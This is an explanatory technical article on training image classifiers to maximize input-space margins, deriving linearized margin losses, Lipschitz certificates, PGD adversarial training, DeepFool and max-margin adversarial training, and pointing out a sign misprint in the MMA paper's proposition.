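# Training deep networks to maximize input-space classification margins

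## How distance to the decision boundary is defined and measured

A neural network that classifies images takes the pixel values of a picture, computes one number for each class, and picks the class with the highest number. Even if the network is accurate on ordinary photographs, anyone with access to it can compute a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice but turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The network divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, one per class, and the original photograph is too close to the edge of its region.

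Several training methods try to move the decision boundary away from the training examples. Some add a loss term that uses the network's scores and their gradients to estimate the distance to the boundary. Others train on deliberately perturbed examples and choose the perturbation size separately for each one. The researchers who developed these methods reported gains in robustness for both kinds, but some of those gains shrank or vanished under stronger attacks, while others held. Judging these results requires knowing how the distance is defined and how inaccurate its measurement can be.

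### Scores, boundaries and two kinds of margin

Write f_1(x), ..., f_K(x) for the scores, also called logits, that a network computes for K classes at input x. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, define the decision boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where f_i(x) = f_j(x). For an example whose true class is y, the boundary that matters is the set of inputs where y ties with another class for the highest score. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, put the distance to it in one formula:

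d(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ such that max over j ≠ y of f_j(x + δ) ≥ f_y(x + δ)

Here δ is the perturbation, a list of changes to the input values, and ‖δ‖ is its size. This distance is the input-space margin, or margin for short. If the network already misclassifies x, then δ = 0 meets the condition and the margin is zero.

The logit margin is a different quantity, defined as the score of the true class minus the highest other score, f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x). One run of the network gives its exact value, which makes it convenient for training. However, it is measured in units of score rather than input distance, so it depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores are 7, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the logit margin is 3. Multiplying every score by ten, which a network can do by scaling the weights of its last layer, raises the logit margin to 30. Every input that produced a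 tie before still produces one, so the decision boundary and the input-space margin stay the same. A loss that rewards only a large logit margin can therefore improve without making any input harder to attack.

### The linear case

The margin also depends on the norm used to measure the size of a perturbation. The l2 norm is straight-line length, the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

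Take a classifier with two inputs and two classes, in which the difference between the class scores is g(x) = 3x1 + 4x2 − 5. The boundary is the line where g is zero. At the point (3, 4) the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, and the question is how far the point has to move to bring that down to zero. For a linear function the answer has a closed form, |g(x)| divided by a norm of the weight vector w = (3, 4):

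| Size of the change measured in | Norm of w to divide by | Distance | Closest boundary point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l2 | l2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 20/5 = 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| l-infinity | l1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (1/7, 8/7) |
| l1 | l-infinity: max(3, 4) = 4 | 20/4 = 5 | (3, −1) |

The norm in the second column is the dual of the norm in the first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives this pairing from Hölder's inequality, which implies that a perturbation whose lp norm is at most ε can change a linear score by at most ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Under an l-infinity limit, the most harmful perturbation changes every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction, so its effect is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Under an l1 limit, it puts the whole change on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. Multiplying g by ten gives a score of 200 and weights of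 (30, 40), but leaves all three distances the same.

A support vector machine, the classic margin-maximizing method, finds the shortest weight vector w that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on its correct side, as Guo and Zhang (2021) explain in their survey *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*. The nearest examples then have a score of exactly 1 and lie at distance 1/‖w‖ from the decision boundary, so minimizing ‖w‖ maximizes this distance.

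The choice of norm matters far more for images than in two dimensions. Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs, ships and trucks. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The usual limit on a perturbation, called its budget, is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8. If a linear classifier's weights are all 0.01 in absolute value, a perturbation that uses the full budget at every coordinate can shift its score by about 0.96. An l2 perturbation of length 8/255 shifts it by less than 0.02. The full l-infinity perturbation has an l2 length of about 1.74, so budgets in different norms cannot be compared by their numbers alone.

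### Why the exact distance is out of reach for deep networks

A deep network has no such closed form. Its layers bend the boundary, and the gradient at x describes the network only near x. A network built with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into polytopes and is a linear function inside each one. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that the linear calculation remains exact for inputs that are at least as close to the decision boundary as to the wall of their own polytope. For other inputs, the closest boundary point may lie in a different polytope, and a network with n ReLU units has up to 2^n on-off patterns to search.

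Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance of an input is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. They built networks that compute arbitrary Boolean formulas, where finding an adversarial example amounts to finding an assignment that satisfies the formula. Approximating the distance is also hard in the worst case. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an l1 lower bound within a factor of roughly ln n of the true distance, where n is the number of neurons.

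Worst-case theorems do not settle whether exact margins are easier to compute for networks trained on photographs than for networks built to encode formulas. In practice, computing them still takes a great deal of computation. Verifiers, the programs that attempt it, fix one ReLU unit as on or off and bound what the rest of the network can do. They discard the case if no error is possible and otherwise split it again. Each query checks only one perturbation size, so finding the margin takes a series of queries. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) sped up such series by up to 1.9 times by reusing what earlier queries had ruled out. Large networks still require a great deal of computation, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that hard queries often remain infeasible within a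 reasonable compute budget.

Computing exact distances takes a lot of computation even for small networks. Marro and Lombardi computed exact l-infinity distances for about 2,300 images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on networks with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The whole process, including the attacks they ran for comparison, took about 45,000 core-hours, and on average the solver still failed to reach the optimum for 16% of the CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained for robustness on CIFAR-10 commonly have millions of parameters.

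### Bounds from above and from below

For a large network, one can bound the margin from above and below. Every successful attack gives an upper bound, because the margin can be no larger than a perturbation that makes the network err. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest such perturbation. For example, in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) run an optimizer that requires a misclassification and penalizes the length of the perturbation, and they tune the weight of the penalty by binary search. They call the resulting distances an empirical upper bound.

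Such bounds were tight on the small networks for which Marro and Lombardi knew the exact distance. The best of seven attacks overestimated it by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. This evidence is limited, since the CIFAR-10 networks classified at most 56% of unperturbed images correctly, and Marro and Lombardi warn that the result may not carry over to other defended models.

Most attacks follow gradients, so they can fail to find a nearby boundary where the gradients are uninformative. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes a natural example, in which a one-step gradient attack became much less effective at locating the boundary away from the training data because the gradients there almost vanished. A training method can produce the same condition around the examples later used to test it, an effect known as gradient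 masking. This increases the measured distance without changing the true margin.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the prediction, so that size is a lower bound on the margin. One simple kind uses a Lipschitz constant, a number C such that the scores never change by more than C times the change in the input. If m is the logit margin and both changes are measured in l2, no perturbation shorter than m/(√2·C) can change the prediction. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) states the theorem for general norms. With m = 3 and C = 2, the guaranteed radius is about 1.06. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both m and C by ten, so the radius does not change. The logit margin therefore gives information about distance in input space if one also knows how steeply the scores can change. A quick way to bound C for a deep network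 is to multiply together a bound for each layer, but the product is usually far too large, which makes the certified radius far too small.

### Robust accuracy as the tail of the margin distribution

Papers more often report robust accuracy than distances. Robust accuracy at budget t is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation of size up to t. These are exactly the inputs whose margin is greater than t. At t = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. The curve of robust accuracy against t traces the upper tail of the margin distribution, and the area under the whole curve is the average margin.

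A large average margin does not guarantee high robust accuracy at any particular perturbation budget. Suppose five test images have margins of 0, 2, 4, 10 and 30, in units of 1/255, under one network, and 0, 9, 9, 9 and 9 under another. Both networks have a clean accuracy of 80%. The first has a larger average margin, 9.2 against 7.2, but a lower robust accuracy at 8/255, 40% against 80%. A method that maximizes the average margin can therefore do worse in the usual comparison, which measures robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

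Because an attack gives an upper bound on the margin, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The share of inputs with a certificate at t is a lower bound on it.

### Projected gradient descent and training with a fixed budget

The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD). Let L(θ, x, y) be the training loss of a network with weights θ, which is high when the network gives the true class y a low probability. For an l-infinity budget ε, PGD starts at a random point within ε of the image x and repeats the update

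x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)) )

The gradient ∇_x L gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The attack moves every value by a step α in that direction. The projection Π then brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. The older fast gradient sign method takes only one step, of size ε, from the original image.

PGD tests one perturbation budget at a time, and its result depends on the strength of the attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of the clean test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Because the network and its margins were the same throughout, the lowest figure is the most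 informative, though it is still only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack at that budget. Partly for this reason, researchers now compare models with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings.

Mądry and colleagues had trained that network to withstand the attack. Their objective, fixed-budget adversarial training, is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

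where E is the average over examples (x, y). The inner maximization looks for the worst perturbation within the budget, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss there. In practice each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and then updates the weights as if the perturbed images were the data. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, justifies using the gradient at the worst perturbation when the loss is smooth and the maximization exact. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but in the experiments the adversarial loss fell steadily all the same.

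This objective does not include the margin. An image 1/255 from the boundary and one 20/255 away get the same ε throughout training. Ding and colleagues object that a small ε leaves the network fragile, a large one reduces accuracy, and no single value is likely to suit every image. In an extreme case of this loss of accuracy, some of the smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD predicted the same class for every input.

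## Derivation of losses that estimate the distance by linearizing the network

An alternative to fixed-budget adversarial training is to put an estimate of the margin directly into the training loss. The estimate uses only the network's scores at the training image and their gradients with respect to the pixels. Elsayed and colleagues published the best-known version in 2018. They derived it by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the image, which causes most of the method's weaknesses.

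### From the pairwise boundary to a loss

Take an image x with true class y, and one wrong class i. The distance from x to the inputs at which these two classes tie is

d_i(x) = min ‖δ‖_p such that f_y(x + δ) = f_i(x + δ)

For a correctly classified image, the smallest of these distances over all wrong classes is the margin. The constraint makes the problem hard, because the scores are complicated functions of δ. Elsayed and colleagues replace each score with its first-order Taylor expansion, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ, where ∇f(x) is the list of derivatives of the score with respect to each input value. The constraint becomes

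(∇f_y(x) − ∇f_i(x))·δ = −(f_y(x) − f_i(x))

This is the same problem as for a linear classifier, with the difference of the two gradients in place of the weight vector w. The shortest δ that satisfies the constraint therefore has length

d̃_i(x) = |f_y(x) − f_i(x)| / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_i(x)‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

This is the linearized distance. Unlike the logit margin, it does not depend on the scale of the scores.

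To turn the estimate into a loss, Elsayed and colleagues drop the absolute value, so that a misclassified image gets a negative distance, and penalize any distance below a target margin γ:

loss(x, y) = A over i ≠ y of max(0, γ − (f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_i(x)‖_q)

The operator A combines the terms for the wrong classes and is either a maximum or a sum. The loss depends only on the boundary with the smallest signed distance if A is a maximum, and on every boundary closer than γ if A is a sum. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, restate the method with this loss multiplied by an adjustable weight and added to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

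Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 7, 4 and 1, the first class is correct, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Let the l1 norm of the gradient difference be 60 for the second class and 300 for the third. The linearized l-infinity distances are then 3/60 = 0.05 and 6/300 = 0.02. If γ is 8/255, or about 0.031, the second class contributes nothing to the loss and the third contributes about 0.011. The third class has the lowest score but the nearest estimated boundary, because its score gap to the correct class shrinks much faster as the input changes.

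### Margins at hidden layers

The same formula applies at any layer. Elsayed and colleagues replace x with h_l, the output of layer l, take the gradients with respect to h_l, and sum the resulting losses over several layers. Backpropagating to the input already computes gradients at the hidden layers, so these take little extra computation.

A distance measured at a hidden layer is easier to estimate but less meaningful. Weinstein, Fine and Hel-Or (2020) argue in *Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks* that the linear estimate in input space loses accuracy very fast away from the boundary, and they use only the last layer. The scores there are a linear function of the features that the earlier layers compute, so the distance formula is exact. However, training can change the features. Doubling every feature and halving the last layer's weights leaves every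 score the same but doubles the distance. To prevent this, they divide the distance by the largest feature norm in the current batch.

Even with that correction, a large hidden-layer distance does not guarantee a large input-space margin, because the earlier layers can stretch a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features. Guo and Zhang report that An and colleagues addressed this by constraining the middle layers to be contraction mappings, which never increase the distance between two points. If every layer below h_l has this property, the input-space margin is at least as large as the margin at h_l.

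### Shortcuts in the computation

The full loss needs the gradient of every class score, and each gradient takes its own backward pass, so CIFAR-10 needs ten passes and ImageNet, a collection of photographs, needs a thousand. Elsayed and colleagues therefore compute the loss only for a few of the highest-scoring wrong classes, and Brooks and colleagues use only the single highest. In the example with scores 7, 4 and 1, using only the highest would miss the nearer boundary and give a loss of zero.

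Elsayed and colleagues also keep training stable by adding a small constant to the denominator, to prevent division by zero when the gradient vanishes, and by clipping the loss so that a single image cannot dominate an update.

The last shortcut Elsayed and colleagues take has the largest effect on what the network learns. They treat the denominator as a constant during backpropagation, which avoids computing second derivatives of the network. These would otherwise be needed because the denominator is already a gradient, and gradient descent requires differentiating the loss with respect to the network's weights θ. They recompute the denominator at every training step, but the weight updates don't account for how the weights affect it.

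Write m for the score gap f_y(x) − f_i(x) and c for the norm in the denominator, so that the signed estimate is m/c. The full derivative is

∇_θ(m/c) = (1/c) · (∇_θ m − (m/c) · ∇_θ c)

With c held constant, only (1/c)·∇_θ m remains. If i is the highest-scoring wrong class, m is the logit margin. The update is then the gradient of the logit margin at the clean image, divided by the gradient norm c, and it contains no information about the network at the boundary.

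A linear score in one dimension shows the difference. Let g(x) = a − bx with a = 4 and b = 2. The boundary is at x = 2, so an example at x = 1 has a margin of 1, and the linearized distance is exact. The derivative of the true margin is 0.5 with respect to a and −1 with respect to b. Holding the denominator constant gives 0.5 and −0.5 instead. The derivative of g with respect to (a, b) at any point z is (1, −z). Dividing this by b gives the correct derivatives at the boundary, z = 2, and the constant-denominator derivatives at the example, z = 1. In a deep network, including the term dropped by holding the denominator constant also shifts the evaluation, to first order, from the clean image to the predicted boundary point.

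The shortcut of treating c as constant also brings back the scale problem. Multiplying all scores by a common factor leaves m/c unchanged, so the full derivative with respect to that factor is zero. When c is held constant, the derivative is instead m/c, which is positive for every correctly classified image. Part of each update therefore goes into enlarging the scores, which does not move the boundary. At the next step c has grown by the same factor, so this enlargement leaves the estimate unchanged.

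The inverse gradient norm can also give too little weight to images near the boundary. Suppose two images both have a score gap of 3, with gradient norms of 150 and 300, so their estimated distances are 0.02 and 0.01. Both distances are below the target margin, but the closer image gets half as much weight in the update.

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, made a similar criticism and tested it on their own related loss. They argue that if no derivative flows through the input gradient, the method only enlarges a normalized logit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 800 units on MNIST. Its test error was 1.79% without a margin term, 1.46% with one that ignored the second derivatives, and 0.90% with the full derivative. Because these are errors on clean images, the experiment shows that the second derivatives matter for training but not how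 much margin they add. Yan and colleagues computed them with ordinary automatic differentiation and applied their method to data sets as large as ImageNet, so treating the denominator as constant reduces computation but isn't necessary.

### How far the estimate can be from the true distance

Even with the full derivative, the loss can only be as good as its linearized estimate of the distance. One-dimensional examples are enough to show how that estimate goes wrong.

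Let the score gap be g(x) = 1 − x². At x = 0.5, the gap is 0.75 and the slope is −1, so the linearized distance to the boundary is 0.75. The boundary is at x = 1, so the true distance is only 0.5. The linearization overestimates the distance because it assumes a constant slope, while the actual slope steepens toward the boundary.

The error is much larger for g(x) = tanh(3(1 − x)) at x = 0. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. The boundary is again at x = 1, so the true distance is 1. At x = 0 the gap is 0.995 and the slope is about 0.03 in absolute value, so the linearized distance is about 34.

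The estimate can also be too small. For g(x) = 1/(1 + x) − 0.2 at x = 0, the gap is 0.8 and the slope is −1, which gives an estimate of 0.8. The curve flattens as x grows, so it reaches zero only at x = 4.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) includes a derivation that keeps the part of the expansion that the linear estimate drops. In the notation used here, if the score gap falls at rate s along some direction at x, the distance t to the tie in that direction is

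t = (m + R)/s

where R is the difference between the true score gap at the boundary and its linear prediction there. In the first example R is −0.25, and (0.75 − 0.25)/1 gives the correct distance of 0.5. In the tanh example R is about −0.97 and cancels almost the whole score gap. The formula is exact, but it is no shortcut, since R depends on the location of the boundary. If one can prove that the remainders are small, however, the formula yields a lower bound on the distance, and *Neural Expansion* uses it in this way.

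Overestimates harm training more than underestimates, because the loss is zero for any image whose estimated distance exceeds γ. Replacing the 3 in the tanh example with a steepness k gives a linearized distance of about 1.8 at k = 1, 34 at k = 3, and 1,100 at k = 5, although the boundary stays at x = 1. A network can therefore bring the loss to zero without increasing the margin, by making its scores flat around the training images and steep just before the boundary.

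A flat score inflates the loss for misclassified images. If the score gap in the tanh example has the wrong sign, the estimate is about −34 and the loss is γ + 34. The inverse gradient norm also weights the update by about 34. Clipping limits the influence of such images, but it doesn't help with a correctly classified image whose distance is inflated, because its loss is already zero. Adding a constant of 10⁻⁶ to the denominator would hardly change either estimate, because the slope of 0.03 is much larger.

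Using the full derivative directly encourages flatter scores, because shrinking c raises the estimate. Holding c constant removes that incentive, which is one advantage of the shortcut, but it does not make the estimate more accurate if the scores become flat for another reason.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, point out that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. The gradient of such a classifier at a training image is close to zero whether the transition is near or far, so the linearized distance is large in both cases and does not distinguish a robust network from a fragile one. The same flatness can cause gradient masking, so a weak attack can appear to confirm the inflated estimate.

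### Earlier uses of the same ratio

*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) derived the same closed form for the l2, l-infinity and l1 norms three years before Elsayed and colleagues. It applied the formula to the softmax outputs, the class probabilities that a network computes by exponentiating its scores and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Using probabilities instead of scores can greatly change the estimated distance. With two classes, the difference between the probabilities is the tanh of half the score gap, so softmax turns the linear score gap 6(1 − x) into tanh(3(1 − x)). At x = 0, the linearized distance is 1, the correct value, when computed from the scores, and about 34 when computed from the probabilities.

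Huang and colleagues avoid most of this error because they never use the length as a loss. They compute the shortest linearized perturbation for each wrong class, rescale the shortest of these to a fixed size c, and train the network on the perturbed image. In their MNIST tests, a step in this direction was slightly more damaging than an l2 step along the gradient of the loss. But finding it took K times as much computation for K classes, so their training runs used the loss gradient instead. They also proposed perturbing hidden representations in the same way, the adversarial-training counterpart of the hidden-layer margins.

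Matyasko and Chau (2017), in *Margin maximization for robust classification using deep learning*, extended the support vector machine's objective to deep networks. Elsayed and colleagues describe the linearization used there as similar to their own. Matyasko and Chau showed that their objective is equivalent to robust optimization, the same kind of min-max problem as in fixed-budget adversarial training. For a linear score, training on the worst perturbation amounts to subtracting ε times the dual norm of the weights from the score. This carries over to a deep network only to the extent that the network is close to linear within the perturbation budget.

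### Using the steepest slope nearby

Hein and Andriushchenko use a ratio of the same form but measure the slope differently, and as a result they get a proof instead of an estimate. The score gap between the predicted class c and another class i cannot close faster than the steepest slope along the way. Their theorem therefore divides the gap by the largest gradient difference anywhere within a radius R of the image:

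α = max over R > 0 of min( R, min over i ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_i(x)) / max over ‖z − x‖_p ≤ R of ‖∇f_c(z) − ∇f_i(z)‖_q )

No perturbation of size up to α changes the prediction. The bound cannot exceed R because the theorem controls the slope only inside that radius. A larger R allows a larger bound but may include steeper slopes, so the theorem takes the best compromise. The three one-dimensional examples come out as follows:

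| Score gap and starting point | Linearized distance | Lower bound from the theorem | True distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 − x² at x = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| tanh(3(1 − x)) at x = 0 | 34 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 1/(1 + x) − 0.2 at x = 0 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 4 |

The lower bound never exceeds the true distance, though in the third case it is less than a tenth of it. The largest slope is easy to find in one dimension but hard to find for a deep network. Hein and Andriushchenko derived usable bounds on it for kernel classifiers and networks with a single hidden layer, and note that the complexity grows rapidly with more layers. Their local bounds on the slope were up to eight times smaller than bounds that hold over the whole input space, so they could guarantee correspondingly larger distances.

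Training instead uses the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which takes less computation. For each training image and each pair of classes, it takes the squared l2 norm of the difference between the gradients of the two class scores at the image, then averages over all images and pairs. The training loss adds this penalty to cross-entropy. The cross-entropy term enlarges the score gap, and the penalty reduces its slope. Each term depends on the scale of the scores. Halving all scores divides the penalty by four without moving the boundary, and only the cross-entropy term counteracts this.

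The guarantee does not hold for the penalty, which measures slopes only at the training images. With k = 5 in the tanh example, the slope at x = 0 is about 0.0009 and the penalty is close to zero, although the boundary is still at distance 1. The theorem accounts for the steep part of the curve near the boundary, but the penalty does not.

Sokolić and colleagues penalize the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual class scores, because, as Guo and Zhang explain, its norm at x is a local Lipschitz constant. In the l2 norm, the difference between any two rows is at most √2 times the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A small Jacobian therefore keeps the denominator of the linearized distance small for all pairs of classes. The penalty is broader than necessary because the Jacobian norm also increases when all scores rise together in some direction,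 even though no class gains on another. The cross-Lipschitz penalty does not penalize such common changes. Both penalties depend only on gradients at the training images, so a steep transition nearby can go unpenalized.

### Repeating the linearization

If one linear step lands in the wrong place, a natural repair is to linearize again from there. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built a minimum-norm attack on this idea. For two classes with score gap g, each step of the l2 version is

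x_{t+1} = x_t − g(x_t) · ∇g(x_t) / ‖∇g(x_t)‖²

DeepFool stops as soon as the predicted class changes, and the perturbation is the sum of all steps. With more than two classes, it computes the linearized distance to every wrong class at each step and moves toward the nearest. In one dimension, the update is Newton's method for finding a zero of g.

Repeating the linearization corrects underestimates well. For 1/(1 + x) − 0.2, the first step from x = 0 reaches 0.8, and the next three reach about 1.95, 3.16 and 3.86. These points approach the boundary at 4 but never cross it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push it over.

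DeepFool can still overestimate the distance, because it does not step back after overshooting the boundary. For 1 − x², the first step goes from 0.5 to 1.25, which changes the class, so the attack returns a perturbation of 0.75 although 0.5 would have been enough. In the tanh example, it jumps by about 34 and stops. Like the result of any successful attack, each of these distances is still an upper bound on the margin, whereas the one-step estimate alone is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe their algorithm as greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, though they believe its results are good approximations in practice.

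In *Deep Defense*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018) built a training loss from the DeepFool attack. Each DeepFool step is computed from scores and gradients that depend on the network's weights, so the length of the final perturbation, ‖Δ‖, can be differentiated with respect to those weights. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, for example, the input gradient is a product of the two layers' weights, taken over the active units. It is differentiable except at points where a unit becomes active or inactive. Yan and colleagues compute the input gradient with a second, "reverse" network that shares its weights with the first, and they chain one copy per DeepFool step. Unlike Elsayed and colleagues, they keep the derivative of the input gradient.

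Their objective adds two sums to the ordinary classification loss:

λ · Σ over correct examples of exp(−c‖Δ‖/‖x‖) + λ · Σ over misclassified examples of exp(d‖Δ‖/‖x‖)

where c and d are positive constants. The first sum rewards longer perturbations for correctly classified images. For misclassified ones, DeepFool searches for the shortest change that would produce the right answer, and the second sum makes that change shorter.

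The exponential concentrates training on images close to the boundary. If c = 10, an image with a relative perturbation of 0.05 gets about twelve times the weight of one at 0.3. The hinge of Elsayed and colleagues has a similar purpose, but it gives equal weight to images within γ of the boundary and none to those beyond it. Yan and colleagues later described that method as roughly a single-step version of *Deep Defense* without the second derivatives and the nonlinear weighting.

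A two-dimensional test in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* shows why some such weighting is necessary. The two classes fill thin vertical strips at horizontal positions −1 and 1. The first strip runs from −4 to 2 in height and the second from −2 to 4. The best separator is the vertical line halfway between them, with a margin of about 1. If training maximizes the plain average of the distances, counting those of misclassified points as negative, the optimal boundary is perpendicular to the line that joins the class centres, (−1, −1) and (1, 1). When this diagonal boundary passes through the midpoint between the centres, the average distance is larger, about 1.41, but one sixth of the points are misclassified. The large distances of points far from the boundary more than offset the negative distances of the misclassified points. On MNIST, training with the plain average gave a higher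 test error than training without any margin term.

For this reason, Yan and colleagues restrict the penalty further in the 2019 method. A correctly classified image contributes only if its perturbation is the shortest in its class within the batch and among the shortest 20% of the whole batch. The margin term and ordinary weight decay together are equivalent to a support vector machine when the model is linear and classifies all training data correctly, the batch contains the entire training set, and the penalty on the shortest distances is linear.

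## Derivation of max-margin adversarial training

Ding and colleagues' method, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), runs an attack to find a nearby point on the decision boundary instead of using the linear estimate at the clean image. It then lowers the network's loss at that boundary point. In practice this looks like adversarial training with a different perturbation size for each image.

### The objective

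MMA divides the training examples by whether the network currently classifies them correctly. It minimizes

Σ over correct examples of max(0, d_max − d(x, y)) + β · Σ over misclassified examples of J(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the margin, J is an ordinary classification loss at the unperturbed image, and β balances the two sums. The threshold d_max has the same role as the target margin γ in the loss of Elsayed and colleagues. If d_max is 12/255, an image with a margin of 5/255 contributes 7/255 and one with a margin of 20/255 contributes nothing. The cutoff prevents points far from the decision boundary from outweighing errors on others, a problem Yan and colleagues found with plain average distances.

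Misclassified images need a separate loss term because their margin is zero and usually stays zero after a small change in the weights, so it provides no gradient to correct them. *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon, Haim et al., 2019) instead makes the distance to the decision boundary negative for misclassified images, so that a single loss moves the boundary toward them and away from correctly classified ones.

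### The gradient of the margin

The classification loss J is easy to differentiate with respect to the weights θ, but the margin is harder because it is the solution of a minimization problem whose constraint depends on θ. Let L(δ, θ) be the logit margin loss at x + δ, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. It is negative where the network is correct and zero on the decision boundary. Let δ* be the shortest perturbation that brings L to zero, so the margin is ‖δ*‖.

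Suppose the weights change by a small amount dθ, and the closest boundary point moves by dδ*. The point has to stay on the boundary, so L stays at zero:

∇_δ L · dδ* + ∇_θ L · dθ = 0

Since δ* is the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary, the boundary there is tangent to a ball around the image. The gradient of the norm and the gradient of L are therefore parallel:

∇‖δ*‖ = μ ∇_δ L

The factor μ is positive. If L increased toward the image instead of away from it, some shorter perturbation would already have caused an error. Combining the two equations gives the change in the margin:

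d‖δ*‖ = ∇‖δ*‖ · dδ* = μ ∇_δ L · dδ* = −μ ∇_θ L · dθ

The gradient of the margin with respect to the weights is thus −μ ∇_θ L(δ*, θ), so lowering the loss at the closest boundary point increases the margin. For the l2 norm, μ is 1/‖∇_δ L‖, so a given reduction in the loss moves the boundary further where the loss changes more slowly with δ.

This gradient needs no second derivatives of the network, unlike an exact derivative of the linearized distance. MMA gets the correct direction from an ordinary backward pass because it evaluates the loss on the boundary.

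This also removes the incentive to enlarge the scores. Multiplying every score by a common factor multiplies L by that factor, but L is zero at the boundary point, so the loss there does not change.

### A missing minus sign

Proposition 2.1 in the final version of the MMA paper, from March 2020, has the opposite sign. Ding and colleagues write the gradient of the margin as C ∇_θ L(δ*, θ), with

C = (∇‖δ*‖ · ∇_δ L) / ‖∇_δ L‖₂²

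Both gradients in the numerator point away from the image, so C is positive. Taken literally, the proposition implies that raising the loss at the boundary raises the margin.

The sign error appears with the linear score g(x) = a − bx, where a = 4, b = 2 and the example is at x = 1. The true margin has derivatives of 0.5 with respect to a and −1 with respect to b. The logit margin loss, L = bx − a, has derivatives of −1 and 2 at the boundary, x = 2. Multiplying these by the printed constant, C = 2/4 = 0.5, gives −0.5 and 1, which have the right size but the wrong sign.

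The last formula for λ in the appendix proof omits a minus sign, and the proposition repeats the error. The proof's first-order condition sets the gradient of the norm plus λ times the gradient of L to zero, so the multiplier λ must be negative. The remark after the proposition still correctly states that gradient ascent on the margin requires gradient descent on the loss at δ*. The algorithm follows the remark, so the misprint does not affect the training method.

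Two later derivations support the corrected sign. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, use the logit margin, which is −L, and state that their multiplier is positive. In their formula, the input-space margin grows when the logit margin at the closest boundary point grows. Atzmon and colleagues derive the motion of a boundary point from the same condition that it must stay on the boundary, and note that their gradient matches that of Ding and colleagues up to a sign. The sign difference alone does not establish an error, because Atzmon and colleagues also use −L, which reverses the sign by itself.

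### What the proposition assumes

The proposition requires a unique δ*. If an image lies at 0 on a line and the network is correct between −1 and 1, δ* could be either −1 or 1. Suppose an update lowers the loss at 1 and moves the right boundary to 1.5. The margin stays at 1 because the left boundary is still at −1. If the same update also moves the left boundary to −0.9, the margin falls to 0.9 even though the loss at 1 has decreased.

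It also requires the norm and the loss to be twice continuously differentiable near δ*, and a matrix of their derivatives to have full rank. The rank condition ensures that a small change in the weights moves the closest point only slightly. It fails, for example, if the boundary curves around the image like part of a circle centred on it. Many boundary points are then almost equally close to the image, so a tiny change in the weights can move the closest point far along the boundary.

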